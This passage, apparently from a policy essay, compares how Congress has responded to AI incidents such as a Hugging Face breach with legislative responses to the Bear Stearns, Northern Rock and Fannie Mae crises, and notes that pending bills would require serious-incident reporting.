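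So far, contained incidents have led to bills in Congress but no law. The Hugging Face breach resembles the failure of Bear Stearns in this respect. It frightened specialists, and Lieu and Moran responded immediately, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it before learning who was responsible. The Fable 5 dispute also ended before Congress had to deal with it. Britain, by contrast, legislated after Northern Rock because ministers still had a failed bank to resolve.

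Members also lack an agreed measure of how close the danger is. At the July 2008 hearing on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Jim Bunning could read out the falling share prices. AI has no such number, so in September 2026 Johnson could call the companies' warnings overstated while Democrats treated the same warnings as a reason to legislate. Both bills would require companies to report serious incidents to the government, which would give later Congresses firmer evidence to debate, but the reports would begin only after one of the bills had passed.
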